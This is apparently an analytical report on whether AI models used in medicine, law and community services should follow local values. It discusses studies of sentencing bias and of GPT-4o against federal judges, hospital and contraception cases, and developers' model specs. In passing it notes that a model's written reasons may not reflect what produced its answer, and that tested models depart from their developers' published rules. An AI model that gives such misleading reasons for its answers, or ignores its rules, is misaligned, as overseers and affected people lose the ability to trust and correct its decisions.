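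It is also not enough for a patient to state a preference. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two clinical cases, one in cancer care and one in cardiology, and added statements of the patient's values, such as that quality of life matters more than length of life. The models acknowledged these values every time, but their recommendations moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a 1-to-5 scale of how aggressive the treatment was. Depending on the model, the change went in the expected direction in 63–100% of the cases where Basu had predicted one. Without any stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.

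This was a very small pilot, and the models rated the aggressiveness of their own advice. There is also no agreed standard for how much the advice should change, since a patient with chest pain may need the same urgent tests whatever she prefers. Making GPT-5.2 list the patient's values first did not help, and having it score each treatment against several criteria raised the number of expected changes from four to five out of eight, which could easily be chance. A clinic can run a similar check by giving its chatbot the same case with opposite preferences and asking a doctor whether the advice changes where it should.

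## Where do local values belong in courts and legal advice?

Courts have a duty to treat like cases alike, so if two people commit the same offence in the same circumstances, neither should be treated worse because of where they live. But lawmakers deliberately leave some questions to local people, so a language model that gave the same answer everywhere would sometimes get the law wrong.

### Where the law leaves room for local judgment

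Juries are the most familiar way for local values to enter a court's decisions. The US Constitution gives a person accused of a federal crime the right to jurors from the state and district where the crime took place. Jurors decide what happened, and in many cases they also apply an open-ended standard, such as whether a driver took reasonable care. Juries in two towns could disagree about the same driving without either making a legal mistake.

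US obscenity law explicitly refers to local values. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a state may ban sexual material only if it meets three conditions: the average person, applying "contemporary community standards", would find that it appeals to an unhealthy interest in sex; it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way; and it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Local standards apply only to the first two. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the Court held that a work's value does not depend on how many local people accept it. It had earlier overturned a Georgia man's conviction for showing the film *Carnal Knowledge*, although a local jury had found the film obscene.

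Sentencing gives judges a different kind of freedom, since a legislature usually sets a range of penalties and the judge chooses within it. US federal judges must consider the offence and the offender's history, but also the need to avoid unwarranted differences between the sentences of similar offenders. Judges have this discretion mainly so that they can respond to the facts of a case, and it is debatable whether a district's general attitude to shoplifting is one of those facts.

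Local values have the most authority in customary and tribal courts. The Navajo Nation's courts apply Navajo custom as law, and South Africa's constitution requires courts to apply customary law where it is relevant, within constitutional limits. These communities have their own institutions for deciding what a norm requires, so developers don't need to infer it from surveys.

### Differences that nobody chose

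Some differences between places arise without anyone deciding to allow them. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses a case in which Kansas law caps damages for pain and suffering and Nebraska law does not. Kansas did have such a cap for injury cases until its Supreme Court struck it down in 2019. By contrast, identifiable legislators created that difference, and voters could replace them and a court could overrule them.

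Chinese criminal law is meant to be uniform. *Equality before the Law* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes two thefts of phones worth 4,000 yuan. One thief received six months in prison and a fine of 1,000 yuan, while the other, in a different region, received nine months and a fine of 4,000 yuan.

To see whether such gaps were systematic, the researchers trained a separate "virtual judge" on sentences from each of seven regions and had all seven predict a sentence for the same cases. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the predictions divided by the standard deviation of real sentences. If two virtual judges predict six and nine months, and real sentences have a standard deviation of six months, the disagreement is 1.5 / 6 = 0.25. The regional virtual judges disagreed much more than virtual judges trained separately on male and female defendants. The measure stayed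 slightly above zero even on artificial data with identical sentences, so some of the disagreement came from the models themselves.

If a developer trained a model on one region's sentencing decisions, accidental patterns in those decisions would become policy. Those patterns may also come from only a few judges. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), models fitted to one judge's decisions made many more errors on another judge's cases. A district may seem lenient on theft because of the habits of the judge who hears most of its theft cases.

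### Explaining, assisting and deciding

How much local values should count depends on what the model is for. A model that explains the law has to get the local law right and should be able to describe local practice. Researchers have built two chatbots for people in Arizona who cannot afford a lawyer, one for evictions and one for marijuana cases. A tenant's neighbours may think that people should leave quietly when a landlord asks, but the eviction chatbot should still explain what defences she has and leave her to decide whether to use them.

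Court staff mostly need a model to follow procedure. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, gives examples from Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the US federal courts' working group on AI. People without lawyers filed 49% of appeals in his court in the previous year, often by hand, and AI turns their handwriting into readable text. Three federal appeals courts also use AI to check whether filings meet their technical rules. Those rules vary from court to court, but checking whether a filing meets them, such as whether a brief is too long, doesn't depend on a community's moral views.

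Courts are most restrictive about letting a model decide. In July 2025, the US judiciary told federal judges not to delegate core judicial functions to AI and to check anything it produces. The senior judges of England and Wales adopted a similar position in October 2026, stating that AI will "support but not replace" judges' decisions (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). Trinidad and Tobago introduced rules on generative AI in court proceedings in July 2026 (Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, *CJ lays out AI rules for Judiciary*, 2026). In the United States, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as close to shelving formal rulemaking on AI.

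Private arbitration may therefore be the first place where models decide disputes. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the American Arbitration Association has already developed an AI platform. Applying community values there would be much easier to justify if both sides had agreed to them, as two members of the same religious congregation or trade association might, than if one side were a customer who had merely accepted a company's standard contract.

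### GPT-4o and 31 federal judges

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o would decide a case as real judges do, using an appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. In the case, a senior officer had been convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The question on appeal was whether prosecutors had to prove that he directed his help specifically at the crimes.

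In the experiment, an earlier ruling by the same court supported either upholding the conviction or reversing it. The defendant had either expressed deep regret and worked for reconciliation after the war, or ridiculed the court and shown no remorse. His attitude was not supposed to affect the legal question. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions of the case 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences that Posner and Saran report.

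| Defendant and precedent | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, precedent supports conviction | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent supports conviction | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Sympathetic, precedent supports reversal | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent supports reversal | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The judges were more lenient to the sympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no reliable effect on them. GPT-4o and the students responded to the precedent but not to sympathy for the defendant. Posner and Saran call this second pattern formalism, which means following legal rules whatever the consequences. Legal realists hold that judges also act on morality, policy and personal inclination.

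However, GPT-4o was not strictly formalist, since it still upheld the conviction in 76% of its runs when the precedent supported reversal. This was not necessarily a legal error, because the precedent was persuasive and not binding, but it suggests a bias towards agreeing with the lower court. The figures for judges are imprecise because only about eight judges saw each version.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o more like the judges by telling it that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account, but it still did not favour the sympathetic defendant. When they told it to reason as a legal realist in the version of the case where it had always upheld the conviction, it wrote about the realities of modern warfare and upheld the conviction again. A developer who tells a model to judge as a particular district's judges do could likewise get local-sounding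 reasons for unchanged verdicts.

Newer models mostly behaved the same way. Of 14 reruns with other models or settings, 12 came closer to the students than to the judges, and the exceptions were both runs of GPT-4.1. Llama 4 Scout did respond to sympathy. GPT-4o read the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which contained the subtle cues, in full. Posner and Saran nevertheless suggest that it might have missed the cues because it read summaries of the longest documents.

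Their second experiment used an ordinary car accident. A judge in Wyoming or South Dakota had to decide whether to apply Kansas law, which limited the victim's damages to $250,000, or Nebraska law, which allowed the full $750,000. Wyoming judges must use the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota judges must use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both people lived. Posner and Saran found that GPT-5 chose the correct state's law every time, whereas 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party. Some of the judges' supposed errors may have been legitimate decisions, since South Dakota's standard leaves room for judgment.

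### Which group should a model match?

Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o's resemblance to students counts against it, because nobody thinks students would make better judges than professionals. This argument is weak because students who lack the experience to run a trial or assess a witness may still be right about how to apply a precedent.

Their better argument is that judges sometimes need to depart from a rule to avoid an absurd or widely unpopular result. If local values belong in judging beyond what the law expressly allows, they belong in these cases. But none of the 31 judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, and three gave reasons that supported the opposite decision. An appeal court cannot correct an influence that never appears in the reasons, and voters cannot object to it. A model trained on those decisions could learn the same leniency and give only the official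 reasons for it.

The right group to match therefore depends on the use. A defendant who asks a chatbot about her chances needs to know how local judges decide cases in practice, including whether they tend to favour remorseful people. A clerk who checks a deadline needs the law students' literal reading of the rule. Neither group is a suitable target for making a decision, because neither federal judges nor law students are a sample of any community. A model should apply the rule where there is one and leave unsettled questions to the judge or jury legally responsible for them.

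Bail decisions can be separated into a factual part and a part that depends on values. New York judges are supposed to consider only whether a defendant will fail to return to court. Posner and Saran describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a statistical model predicted this better than judges did. Using it could have cut jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. Residents can't settle by vote how likely someone is to flee, but they have a claim to be heard on how much risk justifies jailing someone before trial, and legislators could consult them about it. None of these experiments asked defendants, victims or residents what level of risk they would accept, or what they want from a legal chatbot.

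### Changing one fact at a time

Even a model that ignores sympathy may respond to other things that should not matter. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) started with 1,100 Chinese court documents and changed one fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex or whether the trial was broadcast online. They varied 65 such attributes to produce 177,100 versions of the cases, and models sentenced the defendant in each. They removed cases in which an attribute was legally relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

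They measured fairness in three ways:

- **Inconsistency:** how often the sentence changes when the attribute changes.
- **Bias:** whether the changes tend to go in one direction, for example towards longer sentences for men.
- **Imbalanced inaccuracy:** whether the model's sentences are further from the real ones for some groups than for others.

A model can be biased without having imbalanced inaccuracy. Suppose the real sentence is 150 months for both a man and a woman, and a model predicts 100 for him and 200 for her. The model is biased against the woman, but its error is 50 months in both cases.

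Even with randomness set to its minimum, the models' sentences changed in more than 15% of documents on average. Part of this may be noise, since models can still answer the same prompt differently at that setting. The evidence of bias is harder to attribute to chance. Testing 96 attribute values at a 10% significance level should produce about ten false positives, and 14 of 15 models had significantly more. When the defendant's sex affected sentences, models were generally more lenient to women, and when household registration did, they were harsher to people registered in rural areas. Earlier research had found both patterns in real courts.

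Models whose prison sentences were closer to the courts' own also tended to be more biased. This makes it risky to align a model by training it on a local court's record, which contains the court's prejudices as well as its values. Newer and larger models were no fairer, although Hu and colleagues tested mostly small or medium-sized ones. The models were also far too inaccurate to sentence anyone, since they were off by more than five years on average.

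The test assumes that where a crime took place should not affect the sentence. A model that followed each district's attitude to an offence could therefore score worse for doing what its developers intended. If the law allows sentences to differ by district, the fault is in the test; otherwise, the fault is in the model.

### Choosing the jurors

If a community's members disagree, a developer could at least state whose judgments count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system that does this when judging whether online comments are toxic. It learns to predict how each annotator in a pool would rate a comment. The user then chooses the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men, half of them Black. The software draws matching annotators, predicts their ratings, repeats this for many such juries and reports the median jury's verdict.

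Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries with 2.9 times as many non-white members as the standard method implicitly uses. Their choices changed 14% of the classifications. The system also predicted individual ratings better than a model trained on pooled labels, with an average error of 0.62 points compared with 1.05.

Lawyers could use the software to find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. If replacing one of the twelve members is enough, a lawyer should not tell a client that the community's standard is clear.

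If it were used to decide cases, though, the system would lack most of what makes a jury fair. Courts draw potential jurors largely by chance, lawyers for both sides can challenge them, and the jurors hear the evidence and argue about it. In jury learning, one person picks the members and the software predicts their votes without any discussion. A prosecutor with this tool could keep changing the members until the predicted verdict was guilty. Gordon and colleagues tested it only on comments, where wrongly removing a post does much less harm than wrongly sending someone to prison.

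### Is alignment a kind of judging?

Nicholas Caputo argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that people who align models face the same problem as people who theorise about judges. Both want to control how a powerful decision-maker will act in situations that nobody foresaw, and both have only language and past examples to work with. A judge starts with statutes and precedents, while a model starts with principles and training data. When several answers fit the statutes and precedents equally well, the judge has to choose among them by appealing to values such as fairness. Later judges can then draw on her decision and reasons.

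The comparison gives communities another reason to record decided cases as well as rules, but resembling a judge does not give a model the right to act as one. A judge holds a public office, and a higher court can overturn her decisions. Her published reasons also give people something to challenge, even if they are incomplete. A model can write equally good reasons, but they may not be what produced its answer, as Posner pointed out in the lecture that the University of Chicago Law School describes.

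In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) raises a more basic objection to taking values from a community. A population's strong support for a discriminatory policy would not make the policy just. Similarly, a model trained to win the approval of a group of raters is aligned with that group's ratings, which may be unfair. Neuman proposes asking whether the reasons for a decision would still hold if the people involved swapped identities. A district that treats shoplifting leniently could pass this test, but not if it is lenient only to people from established local families.

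The objection is right about justice but does not rule out local values in law. Under *Miller*, local opinion matters because the Supreme Court gave it a limited role, not because the majority is bound to be right. A community-aligned model would need similar permission for each question on which it followed local opinion.

Courts could also use a model to estimate that opinion. In 2024, a US appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, consulted chatbots about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He suggested that models could help judges find the ordinary meaning of words. Pruss and Allen (2025) argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that even if a model could accurately predict ordinary people's answers, this would not give a ruling democratic legitimacy, because deciding how a legal term applies involves judging what the law should require. The same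 applies to obscenity. A prediction that 70% of a county would find a film offensive only estimates what a poll would find, whereas jurors have seen the film and sworn to apply a legal test to it.

### Two districts and one offence

None of these studies tested a community-aligned model in a courtroom, a clerk's office or a legal-aid service, so invented cases have to substitute for trials. Posner and Saran knew of no model built specifically for judging.

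Suppose two districts in one country, Northfield and Southfield, apply the same shoplifting law, which allows anything from community service to six months in jail. For a first offence, Northfield's judges order community service in 80% of cases and jail in 20%, while Southfield's order community service in 30% and jail in 70%. The offenders are otherwise alike.

A chatbot that explains the law should tell people in both districts that the legal range is the same, and then give the local figures. If each district had the same number of cases, a chatbot trained on the pooled record would put the chance of community service at 55% everywhere, which is 25 points too low for Northfield and 25 too high for Southfield. A defendant in Southfield could still complain if she accepted a bad plea deal because the chatbot presented local habit as law. The chatbot should therefore also tell her that a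 judge is free to order community service, and help her find a lawyer who can argue for it.

Suppose clerks use a model to mark files as suitable for community service before a judge reads them. If 100 people in each district meet the written criteria, a model trained on local outcomes might mark 80 files in Northfield and 30 in Southfield. Fifty more people in Southfield than in Northfield would lose their best chance of community service before a judge saw their files, and they would probably never find out. They would have a strong complaint, because a clerical tool would have made part of the judge's decision. The model should mark every file that meets the criteria, in both districts.

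Local alignment does the most damage if the model recommends or imposes the sentence. A model that always chooses the most common local outcome would give everyone in Northfield community service and send everyone in Southfield to jail. The gap between the districts would grow from 50 percentage points to 100. A model that chooses at random in the local proportions would keep the gap at 50 points, but chance would decide who goes to jail.

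A Southfield defendant could then point to an identical offender in Northfield who stayed out of jail, and a Northfield shopkeeper could object that thieves there face no real penalty. Using one national model would answer both complaints, but Southfield's residents could fairly reply that it had removed discretion the law gave their judges. They could defend a stricter approach better by asking the legislature or the courts for a published guideline than by training a model on past sentences. The guideline would have to give reasons, which a defendant could challenge on appeal.

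## When should a local norm be overridden, and who decides?

A statute or a higher court usually settles how much weight a court should give local opinion. A clinic or charity that runs a chatbot seldom has such guidance, so it has to decide for itself which local norms the model should follow and whom to trust to say what those norms are.

### The case for deference

The argument for following a community's norms has three premises:

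1. The community bears the consequences of the model's answers.
2. It knows its own circumstances better than outsiders do.
3. Outsiders have no standing to choose its values for it.

The first premise is largely true. If a chatbot advises a young mother to defy her mother-in-law, her family will live with the consequences, not the developer. But consequences fall on particular people within a community. A patient who learns too late that she is dying loses time that nobody else loses, so the premise sometimes supports one member's wishes over everyone else's.

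In support of the second, Galarneau's *The Communities of Health Justice* points out that people learn what health and illness mean within communities and receive much of their care there. But that knowledge is uneven. A son may know that his mother dreads hospitals but not what she would want to hear about her own scan.

The third premise is the hardest for developers to answer. In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, sees no principled reason to think that a small group of people can determine what alignment means for everyone. Nobody elected the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic. But even if a developer has no authority over a patient, her community may not have any either.

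In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes the *external protections* a group seeks against decisions made by the wider society from the *internal restrictions* it seeks to place on its own members. A clinic that changes an American chatbot to invite relatives into the conversation is seeking an external protection. Having the chatbot hide a diagnosis from a patient who wants to know it is an internal restriction. Kymlicka thinks liberals should support some external protections and reject internal restrictions. The three premises fit his view, since they make a strong case against the developer and a much weaker one against a member who disagrees.

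### Facts and basic rights

A community can decide how gently a chatbot corrects the belief that papaya leaves cure dengue, but community support for the belief doesn't make it true. Defenders of deference can reply that people sometimes have good reason to distrust official medicine. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis while telling them they were receiving treatment. Because of such history, a chatbot should explain the evidence and how certain it is, and researchers should take residents' observations seriously. The chatbot can do this without repeating a falsehood, and the community still has considerable say over emphasis and timing.

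Other norms require wronging someone, as when a family expects help marrying off a 13-year-old. Galarneau would let communities define good care within three national standards, which require them to include every resident of the area, care for the whole person in sickness and in health, and give members an effective voice.

The difficulty is that someone has to write the list of rights. Neuman warns that a model that constantly invokes rights, inclusion and tolerance may reflect the professional culture of modern technology companies, and that calling such a model unbiased makes one historical morality the standard for all others. Kymlicka, who shares some of this worry, holds that a liberal state has no automatic right to impose its principles on a self-governing national minority. He would allow coercive intervention only for gross abuses such as slavery or genocide.

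But refusing to help with a wrong is much less than intervening. The family can still arrange the marriage without the chatbot, and a developer needs less authority to decline to take part than to stop it. This defence is weaker when a chatbot is people's only source of information, because refusing then limits what they can find out. Developers can also partly answer the complaint by keeping the list short and drawing it from treaties the country has ratified.

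### The interests of the person asking

Someone who confides in a health chatbot can reasonably expect it to serve her interests. One objection is that this expectation treats people as if they decided everything alone. *Relational Autonomy* (2000), edited by the philosophers Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, collects essays arguing that people develop and exercise the capacity to decide through their relationships. A patient who lets her son deal with the doctors may be making her own choice, and a chatbot that insists that she decide alone would replace her way of choosing with its designer's. The bioethicist Anita Ho similarly argued in *Relational Autonomy or Undue Pressure?* (2008) that relatives often help patients act on what matters to them.

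But the same theorists also wanted to explain how oppressive relationships damage the capacity to decide. Neuman adds that preferences can adapt to oppressive conditions, so a woman may say she is content with an arrangement because she has never had another. Relational autonomy is therefore a good reason to ask a patient whom she wants involved, but it does not give her relatives the right to answer for her.

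A person's request can also conflict with her own interests. For example, someone who asks an eating-disorder support group's chatbot for a calorie target may be worse off if she gets one. OpenAI warns in its current Model Spec that a model that privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). It wants the model to point out what the user may have overlooked and then leave the decision to the user. The support group can justify a stricter rule, because its members chose a group that keeps numbers out of the conversation and can look them up elsewhere. A hospital cannot justify withholding information in the same way, because its patients have not agreed to it.

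### Internal minorities

Susan Moller Okin, a political philosopher, argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997) that Kymlicka's test misses much of what happens to women, because a group can respect its members' formal liberties while families control daughters and wives at home, where outsiders rarely look. Her example was France, which for years allowed immigrant men to bring in several wives, apparently out of respect for their culture. The policy followed the husbands' account of that culture. When journalists eventually interviewed the wives, the women said they had barely tolerated polygamy in their countries of origin and found it unbearable in cramped French flats.

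The best-known defence of leaving such groups alone is *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992) by Chandran Kukathas, another political philosopher. He argued that a group's authority rests on its members' acquiescence, and that the essential protection for dissenters is the freedom to leave. Okin replied in 2002 that the people with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. Girls, for example, may have less schooling, marry earlier and lose their whole family if they leave.

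Kukathas's argument works better for chatbots than for families, because leaving a chatbot is much easier than leaving a community. A dissenting member can often open a general chatbot instead, but not if her parents control the phone or the community's chatbot is the only one that works well in her language. For exit to be realistic, the community's chatbot also has to indicate when it is leaving a subject out, or she won't know that there is anything to look for elsewhere.

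### A family asks a hospital to hide a cancer diagnosis

Suppose a scan shows that a 74-year-old woman has advanced pancreatic cancer. Her son already knows, and he asks the hospital's AI assistant, which answers patients' questions on a bedside tablet, not to tell her. He says that in their community the family bears such news for the patient, and that hearing it would destroy her hope.

An assistant that deferred to the family would avoid the word "cancer" and refer the patient's questions to her son. She might then agree to chemotherapy without understanding what it could achieve, or miss the chance to settle her affairs. If she asked directly whether she had cancer, the assistant would have to evade the question or lie. She might also not share the family's norm. In *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Leslie Blackhall and colleagues surveyed 800 people aged 65 or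 over in Los Angeles, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. Of the Korean Americans, 47% thought a patient should be told about metastatic cancer, compared with 65% of Mexican Americans, 87% of European Americans and 88% of African Americans.

If people wanted for themselves what they thought right for patients in general, saying nothing would go against the wishes of 47 of every 100 Korean American patients. Telling everyone would go against the wishes of up to 53 of every 100 Korean Americans and up to 13 of every 100 European Americans. These figures are rough, because the survey is three decades old and recorded opinions about patients in general, but they are still good evidence that ethnicity is a poor substitute for asking the patient.

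Under individual choice, the assistant, or preferably a nurse, would ask the patient how much she wants to know and who else should be told. The ethicist Benjamin Freedman called this "offering truth" in a 1993 article on families who want a diagnosis concealed. But the question itself can reveal that the news is bad, and if her son is in the room, she may say what he wants to hear. A hospital can avoid most of these problems by asking every patient in private on admission, before there are any results.

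A rights-based limit would let custom decide how she is told but protect her access to the information. The Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine (1997) entitles people to know the information collected about their health and respects a wish not to know, though national law may make exceptions for the patient's benefit. Both rights belong to the patient, so her son cannot waive them for her. The assistant would not volunteer the diagnosis or lie about it, and it would call a doctor if she asked. But this protects only patients who ask, and a woman who grew up believing that one does not question doctors might never ask.

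The hospital should therefore ask the patient early how she wants news about her health handled, and keep the rule against lying as a fallback. If she answers "talk to my son", the family's custom applies with her authorization. None of these views requires the assistant itself to tell her she has cancer, because a tablet can't see how she takes the news or stay with her afterwards.

### A teenager asks about contraception

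Suppose a 15-year-old asks a health chatbot how to avoid getting pregnant. A religious charity runs the chatbot, and her community disapproves of sex before marriage.

| Position | What the chatbot does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Encourages her to wait and to talk to her parents, and leaves out contraceptive methods | She may become pregnant or catch an infection |
| Individual choice | Explains every method and where to get it, as it would to an adult | It may overlook coercion or abuse, and angry parents may have the service closed for everyone |
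| Rights-based limit | Explains the methods in terms suited to her age, asks whether anyone is pressuring her, and tells her what privacy the law gives her | The answer depends on local law, which may forbid what she needs |

The first premise of the case for deference gives the community little support here, because the girl would bear most of the consequences of a pregnancy. The community's better argument is that she is a child, and adults may restrict children's choices in ways they may not restrict each other's. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child partly supports this argument. It calls on governments to respect parents' guidance as long as that guidance fits the child's "evolving capacities", but it also gives children a right to seek information.

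English law combines the two. In 1985, in a case brought by Victoria Gillick, the House of Lords held that a doctor may give a girl under 16 contraceptive advice and treatment without her parents' knowledge. She must understand what is involved, and the doctor must judge the advice to be in her best interests and should try to persuade her to tell her parents. A chatbot can explain how condoms work, but it is poorly suited to judging her understanding or her best interests, so it should help her reach a nurse or doctor who can.

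The charity can still choose a modest tone and have the chatbot state the community's belief as a belief, but the chatbot should not exaggerate the risks of the pill or claim that condoms don't work. The threat of closure is a more serious consideration, because a chatbot that parents tolerate might help many girls a little, while a banned one would help none. That could justify giving a short factual answer and a referral instead of a full guide, but not a false answer, which would harm the girls the charity kept the service open to help.

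### Fixed limits with adjustable defaults

The usual compromise is for a developer to fix a few limits and let its customers adjust the rest. Anthropic set out its current framework in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), and OpenAI described its own in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026). OpenAI revised the Spec in October, but Mowshowitz found that the revision left the order of authority essentially unchanged.

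| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides the text | Its staff, with contributions from outsiders and from Claude models | Its staff, with a group from several departments approving changes |
| What customers cannot change | Hard constraints, such as never giving serious help with a biological weapon, and basic protections for users | Hard rules, mostly against catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, law-breaking and undermining the order of authority |
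| What a business that deploys the model can change | Other defaults, within Anthropic's policies | Defaults, within the hard rules |
| What users can change | Whatever the business allows, and some protections that exist for users' own benefit | Defaults that the business has left open |

This arrangement gives communities room to apply their own norms. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of OpenAI's rules remain adjustable, with firm limits only where people need protection. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) adds that one of the five values, care, includes following relevant social and professional norms.

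But neither company gives communities their own level of authority. Both treat a clinic as a business and its patients as users. Patients' shared norms reach the model only if the clinic writes them into its instructions, and the arrangement doesn't require the clinic to ask patients first.

The fixed limits also leave much open in the diagnosis case. Anthropic tells Claude to side with the business in a genuine conflict with a user, but not to deceive users or withhold information "in ways that damage their interests". A hospital could tell Claude to leave test results to the doctors, but not to tell the patient that her scan was clear. The instruction the son wants, to say nothing and send her questions to him, falls between these two. He and the doctors might disagree about whether silence damages her interests, and the rule leaves that judgment to the model.

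OpenAI's protection against deception is less clear. In its March account, truthfulness is a default that explicit instructions can override. Its hard rules might still stop a hospital from using the model to mislead a patient, for example where this would break the law.

In the contraception case, Anthropic would let the charity stop Claude from discussing the subject. By default, Claude must still tell the girl that it can't help with this, so she can ask elsewhere, and the charity may not use Claude to prevent her from getting help she urgently needs. That exception could matter a great deal if she had unprotected sex last night, because emergency contraceptive pills work only within three to five days, depending on the type, and work better the sooner she takes them.

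OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists the commitments behind the company's separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. These include putting safety first, encouraging support offline and treating teenagers neither as small children nor as adults. The announcement does not mention contraception, but it calls for extra care over requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret, and a cautious model might apply that to this girl. Advice to seek offline support could also send her to the parents she is afraid of, although a school nurse would fit the principle just as well.

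In both arrangements the company also sets the limits and can change them. In October, OpenAI changed its rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions so that users can override it. Mowshowitz regretted the change but noted an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it made no functional difference. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany, a legal scholar, praises Anthropic's openness but notes that the company's own interests generally take precedence over those of users and businesses. Lawfare, which covers law and security, leaves open whether outside examiners will ever have real authority to amend Anthropic's document. Other developers have begun to publish similar documents, and *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little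 independent guidance on how to write them.

A published limit also protects people only if the model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found consistent gaps between the models' behaviour and their developers' rules. OpenAI acknowledged in October that its models did not yet fully follow the new Spec. A clinic should therefore test the protections it relies on, for instance by having a staff member pose as a patient and ask what her scan showed.

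A clinic could add the missing level itself by publishing a short charter that divides its chatbot's rules into three kinds. Nobody could change the first kind, which would include directing people to emergency services. Patients' representatives would set the second kind for everyone, and each patient could change the third. The representatives would decide whether the chatbot suggests involving relatives by default, and any patient could switch that suggestion off.

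### Who may speak for a community?

Several kinds of body could act as representatives, and each tends to leave someone out.

| Who speaks | Their claim | Whom they may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Elected council | Voters can remove them | People who cannot vote, including teenagers and many migrants |
| Charity | It works with the people who use the chatbot | People it doesn't reach, or whose wishes conflict with its funders' |
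| Forum moderators | They already apply the community's rules | Members who disagree with their decisions |
| Elders or religious leaders | Members recognise them as experts on custom | Women and young people, where custom gives them less say |
| Hospital ethics committee | It has experience of disputes between patients, relatives and staff | Patients, if the hospital appoints all its members |

Okin insisted that women, especially young women, take full part in any negotiation over a group's rights. She thought that older women often come to enforce the customs that once constrained them. A charity that consulted only mothers about the contraception chatbot would risk repeating the French government's mistake.

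The most promising decision-maker for a clinic is a governing board like those of American community health centres, where federal law generally requires a majority of members to be patients. Galarneau cites these boards as an example of effective community voice. Because such a board is responsible for the whole clinic, it has to deal with the chatbot's effects on staff time and patients' trust. But it can still outvote a minority of patients, and people who are very ill or work nights are unlikely to serve on it.

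It would help to separate three tasks that people often treat as one. Elders may know best what a custom requires, and developers should ask them. A body that users can hold to account should decide whether a chatbot follows the custom, and only the patient can give up her own right to information. If a developer lets elders do all three because of their expertise, the people the elders leave out lose all of these protections.

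### Consent, payment, correction and withdrawal

Indigenous peoples have thought harder than most about controlling what outsiders do with their information, partly because of experiences like those of the Havasupai, who live in the Grand Canyon. In the early 1990s, members of the tribe gave blood to Arizona State University researchers, understanding that it was for diabetes research. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestral migrations. The migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. In 2010, the university paid 41 members $700,000 and returned the remaining blood.

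Since the late 1990s, First Nations in Canada have claimed ownership, control, access and possession of data about themselves. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2020), by Stephanie Russo Carroll and colleagues, sets out an international version with four principles, which are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Its central idea is that individual consent is not enough, because data from some members reveal things about all of them. Individual consent is not enough for a clinic's chatbot either, because a patient who tells it how local families handle HIV is also describing her neighbours.

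The group's representatives should therefore agree to the project and its purposes, and each person should also agree to contribute. Both agreements are needed because a council cannot give permission to use a patient's story, nor can a patient give permission to use the tribe's history.

People who spend an evening rating answers deserve a fair hourly rate, whatever answers they give. Paying only the leaders who arrange access would give them a reason to report agreement. Beyond paying individuals, a project should consider what the community will have when it ends. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected more than 300 hours of recorded speech in about ten days and used it to build speech recognition for the Māori language. It has kept control of the recordings under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which requires uses of the data to benefit Māori.

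A patient who thinks the chatbot has misstated her community's norms needs a person to complain to, a deadline for an answer and the right to appeal to someone who doesn't work for the developer. A public list of complaints and changes, without names, would let others see whether the same group's complaints keep being rejected.

Withdrawal is harder. The university could return the blood but could not undo the studies it had published. Similarly, a developer can delete rules from a prompt, or destroy a low-rank correction trained only on one community's examples, but cannot easily remove the effect of examples used to train a shared model. A community that wants to be able to leave should settle how withdrawal would work before it hands anything over.

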